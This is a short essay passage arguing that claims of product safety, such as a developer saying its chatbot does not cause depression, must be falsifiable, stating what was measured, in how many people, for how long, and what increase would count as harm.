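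A belief that a product is safe can be impossible to refute, just as a suspicion can. The believer concludes that the product is safe if no study finds harm, and dismisses any study that does find harm as flawed, on the grounds that a real harm would have come to light earlier. Meta's criticism of Project Mercury may be correct, but someone who uses it to defend the product should be able to describe a better study and say which result would change their mind.

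The same conditions therefore apply to claims of safety. A developer that says its chatbot doesn't cause depression should explain what it measured, in how many people and for how long, and what increase it would have counted as harmful. If it followed 500 users for a month, it could easily have missed a rise in depression from 5% to 5.5% over a year.
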